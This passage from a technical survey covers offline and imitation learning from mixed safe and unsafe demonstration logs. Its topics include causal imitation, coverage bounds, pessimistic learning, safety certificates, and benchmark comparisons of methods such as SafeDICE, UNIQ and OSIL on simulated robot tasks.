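The sum runs over all situations s and actions x. The expert spends time ρ(s) in s, the learner spends ρ_π(s), and r(s, x) is the expert's average reward for taking x in s. Since imitation logs usually omit rewards, the method uses the worst-case r in a family that the analyst specifies. If the result is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert.

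The family of possible rewards has to be fairly narrow. If it includes every reward function, it includes one in which the expert's rarer actions earned proportionally more, so that P(x | s) × r(s, x) is the same for every action. With two actions, the expert would earn twice as much as the learner could be sure of earning, and the learner could never close that gap. The guarantee therefore depends partly on what the analyst already knows about rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly describe using knowledge of the reward's form to find policies that consistently beat the expert.

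CAIL-R adapts GAIL, a method that trains one neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to make them hard to tell apart. CAIL-R multiplies the learner's training signal for each action by how often the expert took that action in the same situation. In a driving simulation where only the expert knew whether the road was slippery, CAIL-R consistently earned higher rewards than GAIL or behaviour cloning.

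CAIL-T is designed for hidden factors that affect only what happens next. Like the causal version of the Bellman equation, it assumes that whenever the expert avoided an action, that action would have led to the worst next situation. Ruan and colleagues tested this in simulations based on intensive-care records, where information such as caregivers' experience may be missing. CAIL-T did best, and the standard methods failed to match the doctors.

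These experiments are encouraging about average performance, but they don't establish the guarantee. The guarantee requires the worst-case gap to close across every environment that fits the log, and each high score comes from only one simulated environment.

### Using the past to filter out noise

Another approach makes stronger assumptions to recover a single policy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden information that the expert used from noise that the expert couldn't see either. Suppose gusts of wind push a car sideways and tug at its steering wheel. The log records the driver's intended steering plus the tug. Gusts last a few seconds, so a gust that is tugging at the wheel has often already shifted the car's recent positions. A cloned policy therefore learns to associate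 those positions with the tug and reproduces part of it in its own steering.

Their method, DML-IL, relies on an instrument. This is a variable that is related to the current situation but not to the current noise, and that affects the action only through the situation. They use the history up to k steps ago, before the present gust began. The learner looks for a policy π for which

average of [aₜ − π(hₜ)], given hₜ₋ₖ, = 0

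where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ the history so far. Given only the older history, the present gust is as likely to push one way as the other, so it averages out. The method first trains a model to generate the latest k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy to predict actions from these generated histories, which do not carry the actual gust.

The method of Shao and colleagues requires noise that is added to the action and becomes independent after k steps, and the analyst must know k or an upper limit on it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that analysts generally can't verify k from the data and that the method doesn't suit all applications, especially in healthcare, where hidden factors often do more than add noise. These assumptions avoid the impossibility result of Ruan and colleagues by excluding the environments it relies on.

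Even then, the method recovers only the average of what the expert would do given the history. Shao and colleagues bound the shortfall in total reward over T steps by

T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

The training error ε can shrink with more data. The number ν grows as the instrument weakens, and c measures how strongly the noise disturbs behaviour. The term δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history doesn't reveal, so a larger log doesn't reduce it. In a 500-step run that earns at most 1 per step, a δ of 0.001 already makes the bound 500, the maximum possible reward.

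In a ticket-pricing simulation, the expert knew about seasonal demand, and unknown operating costs disturbed the prices. After training on 40 runs of 500 steps, DML-IL came closest to the expert, while behaviour cloning earned little more than a random policy. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as a method that ignored the expert's private information, because history from 20 steps earlier revealed little about current demand.

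Averaging demonstrators' actions can be unsafe. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left or the right depending on something the learner can't see, averaging their steering sends the car straight into it. With a mixed log, a policy that infers hidden information from history may also infer that a reckless driver is at the wheel and keep driving recklessly, or wrongly treat its own earlier actions as evidence.

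### Longer tasks and changed conditions

Most tests of causal imitation have used short tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended the method to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. One robot is a four-legged "ant" in shifting wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The other robot is a humanoid subject to earth tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor instead of information about the robot's movement.

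Applying the sequential criterion to thousands of steps would give each decision an enormous set of inputs. Tagor and colleagues assume that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the diagram is the same throughout, so they can solve a short version and reuse the answer. Their learners ignore the compass or vibration sensor. They combined this choice of inputs with two existing learning methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn. These are the percentages of attempts that reached the goal:

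| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The evidence is strong for the ant but weak for the humanoid in the large maze, where even the expert rarely succeeded and the differences are within the margin of error. The learner never sees the ant's true direction, so the imitability condition does not strictly hold there either, and the results are good approximations without a guarantee. SQIL and IQ-Learn also learn by acting in the environment, which a learner with only a log can't do.

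The ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones during training, and sometimes better. Their performance dropped sharply only when the wind or tremors followed a different pattern than in the demonstrations, so testing them under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

Tagor and colleagues worked out a small case exactly. A sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed route succeeds only in calm weather. The expert takes whichever route she is facing, and the learner has a compass that wind deflects. If it is windy a quarter of the time, the expert succeeds on 75% of trips and a learner that follows the compass succeeds on 69%. If it is windy three quarters of the time, those rates fall to 58% and 40%. A learner that ignores the compass and takes each route as often as the expert did matches her success rate in both climates. Always taking the sheltered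 route would give a 75% success rate in either climate.

### From matching the expert to limiting cost

Imitation needs no recorded outcomes only because it assumes that the demonstrators did well. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they say that if the expert's performance is above some threshold, a policy that matches it is too. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise uses imitation when an expert produced the log but the log can't identify the effects of actions. With a mixed log, nobody can assume that the demonstrators were safe. The drivers at the junction were over budget, so a learner that matched them perfectly would be too.

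A learner can also match the demonstrators' reward without matching their harm. Suppose the time a car takes to cross the junction depends only on its speed. Going fast on a random 60% of passes then reproduces the drivers' journey times exactly, because pedestrians affect those times only through the choice of speed. But this policy raises near misses from 7% to 8.7%. Anyone who applies the backdoor criterion for safety therefore has to use harm rather than reward as the outcome.

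Changing the target from the expert's reward to a limit on cost removes the comparison with the demonstrators. The bounds that Ruan and colleagues use for rewards carry over to costs. If hidden factors affect the cost of an action but not where it leads, a policy is certain to meet a budget b when

Σ ρ_π(s) × π(x | s) × [P(x | s) × c(s, x) + (1 − P(x | s)) × c_max] ≤ b

Here ρ_π(s) is the expected number of times the policy visits situation s in a run, c(s, x) is the average recorded cost when demonstrators took action x in s, and c_max is the largest possible cost of one step. If hidden factors also affect which situation comes next, the test must consider every set of next-situation probabilities that fits the log and use the highest total.

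A policy can pass this test even when the demonstrators were over budget. Suppose the operator could send cars through a nearby roundabout, where 98% of drivers went slowly and 1% of those slow passes ended in a near miss. If the redirected cars meet the same conditions as the logged ones, always going slowly there leads to near misses on at most 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, of passes, where the 2% counts every pass on which the logged driver didn't go slowly as a near miss. That is within the 6% budget, however badly people drove at the junction.

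The test needs recorded costs, or at least an upper bound on them, and it is hard to pass where demonstrators disagreed. In mixed logs, most of that disagreement is between careful and reckless people. Suppose a log does record pedestrians, and 30% of drivers sped past them. Even if nobody who slowed down ever had a near miss, the worst-case rate of near misses from slowing down there is at least 30%, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the speeding drivers had slowed down.

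## What does a log prove about cases it rarely or never contains?

Suppose a log records everything that influenced both the demonstrators' actions and the outcomes, so there is no hidden confounding. We can then estimate a policy's harm from the runs in which demonstrators did what the policy would do, but there may be very few of those runs, or none.

### Runs without an accident

If a log of 3,072 ten-step runs contains no accidents, the behaviour policy's accident rate could still be above zero, because a rare accident could easily fail to show up. If the accident rate per run were p, the chance of seeing no accidents would be (1 − p)^3072, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0975%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the behaviour policy has an accident on fewer than about 1 run in 1,000.

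Suppose a target policy takes, at each of the ten steps, an action that demonstrators took half the time. A logged run matches this policy at every step with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so only about three runs match. If none of those three runs had an accident, the 95% upper bound on the policy's accident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take about 3.1 million logged runs.

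A longer log would fix this shortage of data. But if the demonstrators never took the policy's action at one of the ten steps, no run would match the policy, however long the log became.

Importance sampling extends the idea of matching to policies that choose at random. It weights each logged run by the probability that the target policy would produce it, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy would. If the target policy is at most C times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action, a run of H steps can have a weight of up to C^H, and the number of runs needed grows in proportion. In this example C is 2 and H is 10, so C^H is again 1,024. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this the curse of horizon.

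If the risk at each step depends only on the recorded situation and the action, a learner can tighten the bound by pooling steps from different runs. In the simplest case, every step has the same situation and the same risk. The log then contains about 15,360 steps in which the target policy's action was taken without an accident. This bounds the risk at about 0.02% per step and about 0.2% over ten steps, compared with a bound of 63% from whole runs.

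The improvement comes entirely from the assumption about risk. Suppose the action is braking hard, and doing it ten times in a row overheats the brakes, but the log doesn't record their temperature. The heat makes the tenth hard braking more dangerous than the first, yet temperature isn't a hidden confounder if drivers never noticed it. Only the three matching runs contain any evidence of the added danger.

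### Measuring coverage

When pooling is justified, the target policy's situations and actions need to appear in the log, but its whole runs don't. The usual measure of this is the coverage coefficient, also called the concentrability coefficient:

C(π) = largest value of d_π(s, a) ÷ d_log(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the share of steps on which the target policy would be in situation s and take action a, and d_log(s, a) is the share of logged steps that contain that pair. If the policy would ever produce a pair that is missing from the log, the coefficient is infinite.

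In the invented figures for the junction, drivers went fast on 100 of the 400 passes with a pedestrian near and on 500 of the other 600. If the log had recorded the pedestrians, three policies would have these coefficients:

| Policy | Ratio with a pedestrian near | Ratio with no pedestrian | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 40% ÷ 10% = 4 | 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 | 4 |
| Always slow | 40% ÷ 30% = 1.3 | 60% ÷ 10% = 6 | 6 |
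| Slow near pedestrians, fast otherwise | 40% ÷ 30% = 1.3 | 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last policy has the best coverage because it is closest to what drivers usually did. Its estimated near-miss rate is 5.8%, within the 6% budget, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 7.1%. Showing that it meets the budget would take roughly 46,000 passes. But if drivers had never gone fast near a pedestrian, the near-miss rate for always driving fast could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%, however many passes were logged.

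A coefficient can be high even when little harm could be hidden. Always driving slowly has the highest coefficient of the three only because few drivers went slowly on an empty road, where slow driving is probably harmless.

Extra assumptions can make up for missing cases. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients that stay finite when some pairs are missing, as long as the outcome depends on features that the log does cover. If risk rose linearly with speed, passes at 30 and 50 km/h would be enough to work out the risk at 60. But a car that can just stop in time at 50 km/h may hit someone at 60, and the log has no passes at 60 that would show this.

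When a problem has too many situations to estimate each one separately, a learner fits a function that predicts total cost from the situation and action. A common method fits this function repeatedly, each time to the immediate cost plus its own previous prediction for the next situation. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the predictions can diverge even with unlimited data and a family of functions that contains the right answer. The usual remedy is to assume that the family can also represent every intermediate target, but enlarging the family can break this assumption.

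### How much data does weak coverage require?

Suppose an action either never causes an accident or causes one 1% of the time. Ruling out the second possibility with 95% confidence takes about 300 tries without an accident. If demonstrators took the action once in every 1,000 steps, the log needs about 300,000 steps, and no method of analysis can reduce that number without further assumptions. If they never took the action, the log would be the same under either possibility.

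General results for learning have the same form. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a learner can get within ε of the best policy from a number of samples proportional to

|S| × H² × C* / ε²

where |S| is the number of situations, H is the length of a run and C* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Doubling C* doubles the data required, and halving ε quadruples it. The survey credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with proving that a finite C* is necessary as well as sufficient. It adds that, if C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the behaviour policy.

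That last claim is too strong if it covers every log with an infinite C*. Suppose demonstrators chose by coin toss between a harmless action and a harmful one, and never tried a third action that was better than both. C* is infinite, but a learner can still identify the harmless action and always take it. The claim is reasonable for the worst case, where the log contains nothing better than the demonstrators' average.

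A log usually cannot cover every policy well. In an example that Jiang and Xie discuss, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, like the branches of a tree. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible final states, so whatever the log contains, some policy has a coefficient of at least 1,024.

### Pessimism

A learner that treats all its estimates as equally reliable will tend to favour the cases with the least data. *A Tutorial* (2025) warns that partial coverage can lead an algorithm to give unrealistically high values to actions that the log barely contains. Suppose demonstrators took action A 2,000 times with 20 near misses, and action B five times with none. The estimated near-miss rates are 1% and 0%, so a learner that compares only these rates chooses B.

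A pessimistic learner instead ranks actions by their worst plausible value. The 95% upper bound on the near-miss rate is about 1.5% for A and 45% for B, so the learner chooses A. B may well be safer, but five tries are too few to show it.

This leads to a useful guarantee. Let c(a) be the true cost of action a, let U(a) be an upper bound on it, and let â be the action with the lowest upper bound. As long as all the bounds hold,

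c(â) ≤ U(â) ≤ U(a) for every action a

The chosen action is therefore at most U(a) − c(a) worse than any alternative a. A learner does at most slightly worse than a well-covered alternative, however badly the log covers everything else. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same point about long runs, where the log needs to cover only the situations and actions that the best policy visits for a learner to compete with that policy.

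Over long runs, the learner also has to allow for uncertainty about where each action leads. One method that Jiang and Xie describe keeps every value function that fits the log well enough and scores each policy by the least favourable one, which for cost is the one that predicts the highest total.

A learner can do nearly as well as any well-covered policy and still be unsafe, because all the well-covered policies might be over budget. To certify a policy, we have to compare its upper bound with the budget. If the budget in the example were 1%, neither action would pass.

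Adding a limit on total harm also makes pessimism harder to apply. A common approach sets a penalty for harm, finds a policy that does well under that penalty, then raises or lowers the penalty according to the policy's estimated harm. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) points out that this search passes through intermediate policies that the log may not cover. When it doesn't cover them, the estimates of their harm are unreliable, and so is the penalty based on those estimates.

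PDOCRL learns a policy together with a weight for each logged step, so that the weighted log resembles what a good policy would do. This avoids estimating the harm of intermediate policies that the log covers badly. If the log covers the best policy that meets the budget, PDOCRL returns one that is nearly as good and nearly within budget. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on the coverage coefficient and a family of functions rich enough to contain the correct ones. When every demonstrator was reckless, the log may not cover the best safe policy at all.

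Some recent work averages over possible models of the environment instead of assuming the worst case. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) weights each model by its probability given the data. This gives a weaker coverage condition than the worst-case one, so more policies satisfy it. But for an action that nobody tried, the estimate depends on the probabilities the analyst started with. That may be acceptable for earning rewards, but it is a poor basis for certifying safety.

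### Testing a policy before adopting it

Ordinary confidence bounds hold for a policy chosen before anyone looked at the data. A company that compares thousands of policies on one log and keeps the best may keep one that scored well by chance. If 2,949 candidates are unacceptable and a test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one, about 295 would pass.

One solution is to divide the permitted error among the candidate policies. If the test requires accident-free runs, each policy then needs about four and a half times as many of them as it would if tested alone. Another is to choose a policy using one part of the log and test it on the rest, which leaves less data for both steps.

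Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, developed a test that uses the whole log both to choose candidate policies and to test them. It shortlists policies whose results look acceptable, adding random noise to each policy's score and to the threshold. The noise limits how much any single record can affect the shortlist, so reusing the same records for testing requires only a modest correction. The method then computes stricter confidence bounds for the shortlisted policies, discards any that might fail a requirement, and returns the one with the best estimated performance. If none is left, it returns a baseline policy chosen in advance.

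Each requirement, called a guardrail, sets the smallest acceptable fraction of the baseline's result. The chance that the returned policy violates any guardrail is at most α. Cho and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which a large technology company randomised text messages to its users. They set α to 10% and searched 2,949 policies for one that improved user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. They drew samples of different sizes from about 13,000 test observations.

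Their method never returned a policy that broke a guardrail in these simulations. It also found acceptable policies more often than the alternatives did, with improvements of up to 300%. This is good evidence that the method wastes less data, but the setting is much easier than that of most mixed logs. Each decision is independent of the others, the experimenters know the probability of each treatment, and every user has some minimum chance of receiving each treatment, which rules out missing cases by assumption.

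Falling back on a baseline is safe only if the baseline itself is safe. When the baseline is the behaviour policy, the log contains more evidence about it than about any other policy, and 3,072 runs without an accident would be a strong argument for keeping it. But the drivers at the junction were over budget, so falling back on their policy would not make the road safer.

### Logs with few violations

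A log without accidents is good evidence about the behaviour policy but can be poor training data for a new policy. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. Every logged state is safe, including the last one before each stop, from which the robot would otherwise have crashed a moment later. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states safe but infeasible in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. A learner that treats all logged states as equally safe gets no signal to avoid them.

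Xue and colleagues removed every unsafe record from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks. Neither behaviour cloning nor FISOR, a method that learns which states still allow a safe continuation, then produced a safe policy on any task. Adding their method, PROCO, to FISOR produced safe policies on 15 tasks, though the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. The stated aim is no violations, but the tests count a policy as safe if its violations stay within a small positive limit.

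PROCO supplements the log with a cost function and a set of models that predict the next state. A language model writes the cost function from a description of the safety rule, with instructions to err on the side of caution. PROCO checks the function against 100 unsafe samples and the safe log, and the language model tries again if the function misses a violation or flags too many safe states. The learner trains the predictive models on the log and uses them to simulate short continuations from logged states. Some of these continuations end in violations that never happened in the data.

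From these simulations, the learner estimates how bad things must get after each action, assuming that it chooses well from then on:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{ h(s), worst predicted V(s′) }

Here h(s) is positive if s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise, and V(s′) is the lowest Q available in the next state s′. The worst prediction is taken over all the models. If Q is positive for every action, the state is infeasible.

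Xue and colleagues proved that this calculation detects every infeasible state under two main assumptions. First, every infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. Second, the models' predictions include the true next state for every state and action. The discount factor γ must also be close enough to 1.

The second assumption is the doubtful one, because it covers the cases that the log lacks. If no logged robot ever turned sharply at full speed, we can't tell from the data whether any of the models predicts that turn correctly. The paper acknowledges that exact accuracy is rare and gives a weaker result, in which the estimated danger can fall by an amount proportional to the model error times the number of steps before the violation. PROCO therefore uses a cautious cost function that marks states near a collision as unsafe, so the models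 don't have to predict as far ahead. In the navigation tasks, where the environment was hard to predict, longer simulations made the policies less safe. Neither theorem bounds the cost of the final learned policy.

The experiments also show that violations in a log can both help and harm a learner. When Xue and colleagues put back 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data, PROCO's average cost rose moderately. They think this is because part of the training still copies logged actions, including the unsafe ones. FISOR was much less safe than PROCO when violations were scarce, but with all the unsafe data restored, choosing between them meant trading safety against reward. Unsafe runs help a learner find the boundary of safe behaviour if they are marked as unsafe, but otherwise it treats them as behaviour to imitate.

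### Predicting an agent after its environment changes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from a log of the agent's own behaviour. They assume the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can't see the model, but knows the distribution of outcomes, including utility, after each decision in the original environment.

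An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts what each decision would lead to there. Many models can meet this condition and still make different predictions about other environments. The agent is weakly predictable after a change in the environment if at least one decision is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the data, so an observer can rule that decision out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

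Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone sets a variable Z to a value z. For each decision, let p be the share of original cases that were in the context of interest and already had Z = z, and let m be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the share of cases where Z had some other value. Then the expected utility of that decision after the change lies between

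lowest = m × p / (p + q)

highest = (m × p + q) / (p + q)

The observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other decision. The q cases cause the uncertainty, just as passes at the other speed caused it in the natural bounds for the junction.

In their medical example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to maximise good outcomes. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the types already have blood pressure at the level Z = 1. The system then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. Here are the rates of good outcomes in the original data and in two models that both fit those data perfectly:

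| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients with Z = 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. An observer could not tell which model a system had by watching it treat the original patients for longer. The observer knows the effect of each treatment on those patients, but the patients who already had Z = 1 may not resemble everyone else, because a patient's type affects both blood pressure and the response to treatment.

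The theorem puts the expected utility of treatment 1 between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues state the result as a preference gap, the expected utility of one decision minus that of the other. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 as low as −0.8. A treatment can be ruled out only if the lowest gap in favour of the other is above zero, so neither can be ruled out here.

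With the same outcome rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the original patients had Z = 1, because the lowest value for treatment 1 would then be above 0.67 and the highest for treatment 0 below it. As with coverage, prediction gets easier when the original environment contained many cases like the new ones.

### What does assuming rationality buy?

The ranges above describe possible outcomes without assuming anything about how the agent chooses. To predict its decisions from them, an observer must also assume that the agent is rational, since an irrational agent could know that treatment 1 was better and still choose treatment 0. Under this assumption, the observer can sometimes rule out an unsafe decision that nobody has tested in the new environment.

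Predictions become weaker as the assumptions become more realistic. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent whose internal model of the original environment has probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The lowest gaps then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an agent that notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds a threshold λ, so the lowest gap must be above λ instead of zero. If λ were 0.1, the observer would need about 73% of the original patients to have had Z = 1, up from 67%.

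An agent may also pursue a goal that only resembles the recorded one. If the outcome is good by the agent's own measure at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good, the lowest gaps fall slightly, to −0.64 and −0.82. Each is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, so it is always negative. This assumption alone can't rule out any decision, however much data the observer has, because it doesn't limit how good the outcome might be by the agent's measure when the recorded outcome is bad.

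Knowing only that some part of the environment will work differently, but not how, is just as unhelpful. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data contain. The bounds tighten if the observer sees the agent in several environments or knows part of the causal diagram.

Whether an agent has a usable internal model depends on how it was trained. On a conference poster, Bellot and colleagues list conditions under which other work has found that agents learn one, such as the ability to adapt to a large enough variety of changes. An agent trained by trial and error to maximise a reward may come close to meeting these conditions. A policy cloned from a mixed log fits them less well. If it copies careful drivers half the time and reckless drivers the other half, its choices may not maximise any single goal, in which case the theorem doesn't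 apply.

### When the log makes an action look too safe

If demonstrators reacted to something the log doesn't record, a safety certificate can't rely on risks estimated from the log. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example in which an action is safe 100% of the time in the log but would be safe only 55% of the time for a controller that can't see what the demonstrators saw.

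Their certificate is a test that a controller applies before each action. An action passes if taking it and then following a reference policy is at least as likely to keep the system safe for the rest of the run as following the reference policy from the start. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the system stays safe 95% of the time after the first and 75% of the time after the second. The reference policy then keeps the system safe 85% of the time, so only the first action passes.

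At least one action always passes, because the best action can't be worse than the average. Since no permitted action lowers the expected probability of staying safe, a probability that starts above 1 − ε stays there on average throughout the run. The certificate preserves safety that the reference policy already provides, so using it requires first finding a reference policy that is safe enough from the starting point.

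The controller also needs the real probabilities, not the ones in the log. Jing and Nakahira show how to obtain them when the log records a mediator, which is something that carries the whole effect of the action. Suppose drivers choose a car's sport or eco mode, the mode affects near misses only through speed, and a hidden pedestrian affects the choice of mode but has no other influence on speed. In this invented log, the modes are equally common, and near misses occur at these rates:

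| | Fast passes | Slow passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport mode (fast 80% of the time) | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Eco mode (fast 20% of the time) | 16% | 8% | 9.6% |

Sport mode looks safer because drivers avoided it near pedestrians. To correct for this, we first average the near-miss rates over the modes at each speed, which gives 10% for fast passes and 5% for slow ones. We then weight these rates by how often each mode leads to each speed. Sport mode would cause near misses on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% of passes, and eco mode on 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. This calculation, called front-door adjustment, identifies the true risks even though the log doesn't record pedestrians. It fails if drivers also brake when they see a pedestrian, because the pedestrian then affects speed directly.

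Jing and Nakahira also assume that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, given the visible situation. They tested the certificate in a simulated drive on a road whose slipperiness the controller couldn't see. The human drivers in the log had braked harder when the road was slippery. The certificate met its target of an 80% chance of long-term safety, while a standard controller that relied on the logged statistics didn't. However, the certificate used an unbiased estimate of the true probabilities supplied by the simulation, so the test left out the harder step of recovering them from a log.

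## How safe are agents trained on mixed logs in practice?

The guarantees so far depend on assumptions that are hard to check on a real log. Researchers can test safety more directly by training a policy on a mixed log, running it on a simulated robot and adding up the harm it does.

### The DSRL tasks

Much of this work uses DSRL, the collection of logs with a reward and a cost at every step. Haroon and Fleming tested methods on 15 of its tasks. In five, a simulated robot such as HalfCheetah or Swimmer earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In the other ten, a simple robot called Point or Car moves to a series of goals, presses buttons or circles an area, and incurs cost when it enters a hazard, touches an obstacle or crosses a boundary.

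Each step has a cost of at most 1, so a 1,000-step run could have a total cost of up to 1,000. The budget per run is 20 for the speed tasks and 25 for the others. To score a method on a task, Haroon and Fleming trained it several times from different random starting points and usually ran each resulting policy 100 times. The method counts as safe on that task if its average cost is within budget, and its reward matters only if it is safe.

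Depending on the log, between 9% and 52% of the runs were within budget, so a policy cloned from the whole log was safe on only two of the 15 tasks. On Ant, its average cost was 175, almost nine times the budget.

A policy can pass this test and still produce many bad runs. Even when Haroon and Fleming cloned only runs that were within budget, nearly a quarter of the new runs across the 15 tasks went over it.

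### Learning from known unsafe runs

Several methods start with a small set of known unsafe runs and a large unlabelled mixture. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) estimates safe behaviour by subtracting the unsafe part from the mixture, as in the three-action example but for every combination of situation and action. The data don't determine what share of the mixture is unsafe, so SafeDICE assumes the largest possible share. This is too high if safe demonstrators occasionally do everything that unsafe ones do.

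Suppose the action that best separates safe from unsafe demonstrators is one that the safe ones take a tenth as often. The estimate of safe behaviour can then be off by up to 0.1 in total variation. (The published bound is about 0.09 because of a sign error in the proof.) The estimation error makes SafeDICE's target, which is this estimate, more cautious than the safe demonstrators were. SafeDICE then clones the mixed demonstrations, giving more weight to the steps that fit its target.

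On five simulated tasks, SafeDICE did better than four alternatives on almost every measure of safety. But the logs suited it well, because Jang and colleagues generated each mixture from one safe agent and one unsafe agent. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In the 12 settings tested in *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024), SafeDICE reduced the average cost by at most 28% compared with plain cloning, and slightly increased it in two settings. The mixtures in *UNIQ* also came from one safe and one unsafe policy, so a wrong number of demonstrator types can't explain these results.

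UNIQ trains a policy whose situations and actions differ as much as possible from those in the unsafe runs, rather than inferring what the safe demonstrators did. It learns a reward that is low for unsafe behaviour, then clones the mixed logs with more weight on actions that lead to high reward. Because few runs are known to be unsafe, it estimates their average reward from the mixed logs, weighting each step by how much more common it is among the unsafe runs.

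This approach assumes that behaviour unlike the unsafe runs is acceptable. UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 settings, but its average costs ranged from 12 to 144, compared with 43 to 224 for cloning the whole mixture. It would have met the budget of 25 used in DSRL's navigation tasks in four settings. It also lost a lot of reward on the button tasks, earning 9 in one of them where cloning the mixture earned 26. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unsafe actions left no high-reward options.

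UNIQ's average cost on one button task ranged from 12 to 56 depending on the proportion of safe runs in the unlabelled mixture, although in theory the mixture's quality shouldn't affect what UNIQ learns.

### Learning a cost from unsafe runs

Another approach, SafeMIL by Burnwal and colleagues, first learns a cost function by comparing groups of runs, called bags. One bag contains K known unsafe runs and the other contains K runs from the mixture. SafeMIL trains the function to give each step a cost between 0 and 1, so that the average total cost is higher in the unsafe bag.

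If all unsafe runs have about the same cost, this ordering is correct whenever the unlabelled bag contains at least one safe run. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the safe share of the mixture and K is the number of runs in the bag. When p is 10%, the probability is 10% for single runs, 81% for bags of 16 and 99.9% for bags of 64. On Swimmer, the learned policy became safer as the bags grew, but only up to a certain bag size.

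But the function can order bags correctly without identifying which steps were harmful. If most reports of dangerous driving came from daytime, it could separate the bags by penalising daylight. More reports from the same source would only strengthen that pattern.

SafeMIL then applies behaviour cloning to the mixture, giving each run a weight that falls exponentially with its estimated cost. Burnwal and colleagues tested it on six DSRL tasks, with 50 unsafe runs and 200 unlabelled ones. SafeMIL outperformed the alternatives on the three speed tasks and on PointGoal1, but another method was safer on PointCircle2. The researchers built the mixtures from runs in the top and bottom quarters of cost, leaving out the intermediate runs that would have been harder to classify.

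The same three researchers dropped that restriction in their next method. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow the mixture to contain runs with any level of cost. They learn a cost function by comparing unsafe runs with unlabelled ones, use it to predict the total cost of a policy π, and then minimise

−average of log π(a | s) + λ × predicted total cost of π

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second penalises harm, with a weight λ that rises when the policy's actions appear more harmful than the demonstrators'. OSIL uses no reward data, so it assumes that the demonstrators earned high rewards and that staying close to them therefore preserves performance. It also assumes that the known unsafe runs are more harmful on average than the mixture.

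OSIL was the safest method tested on the same six tasks. SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning on most of them. As Burnwal and colleagues reduced the unsafe set on PointCircle2 from 50 runs to 5, OSIL gradually became less safe but still outperformed the alternatives.

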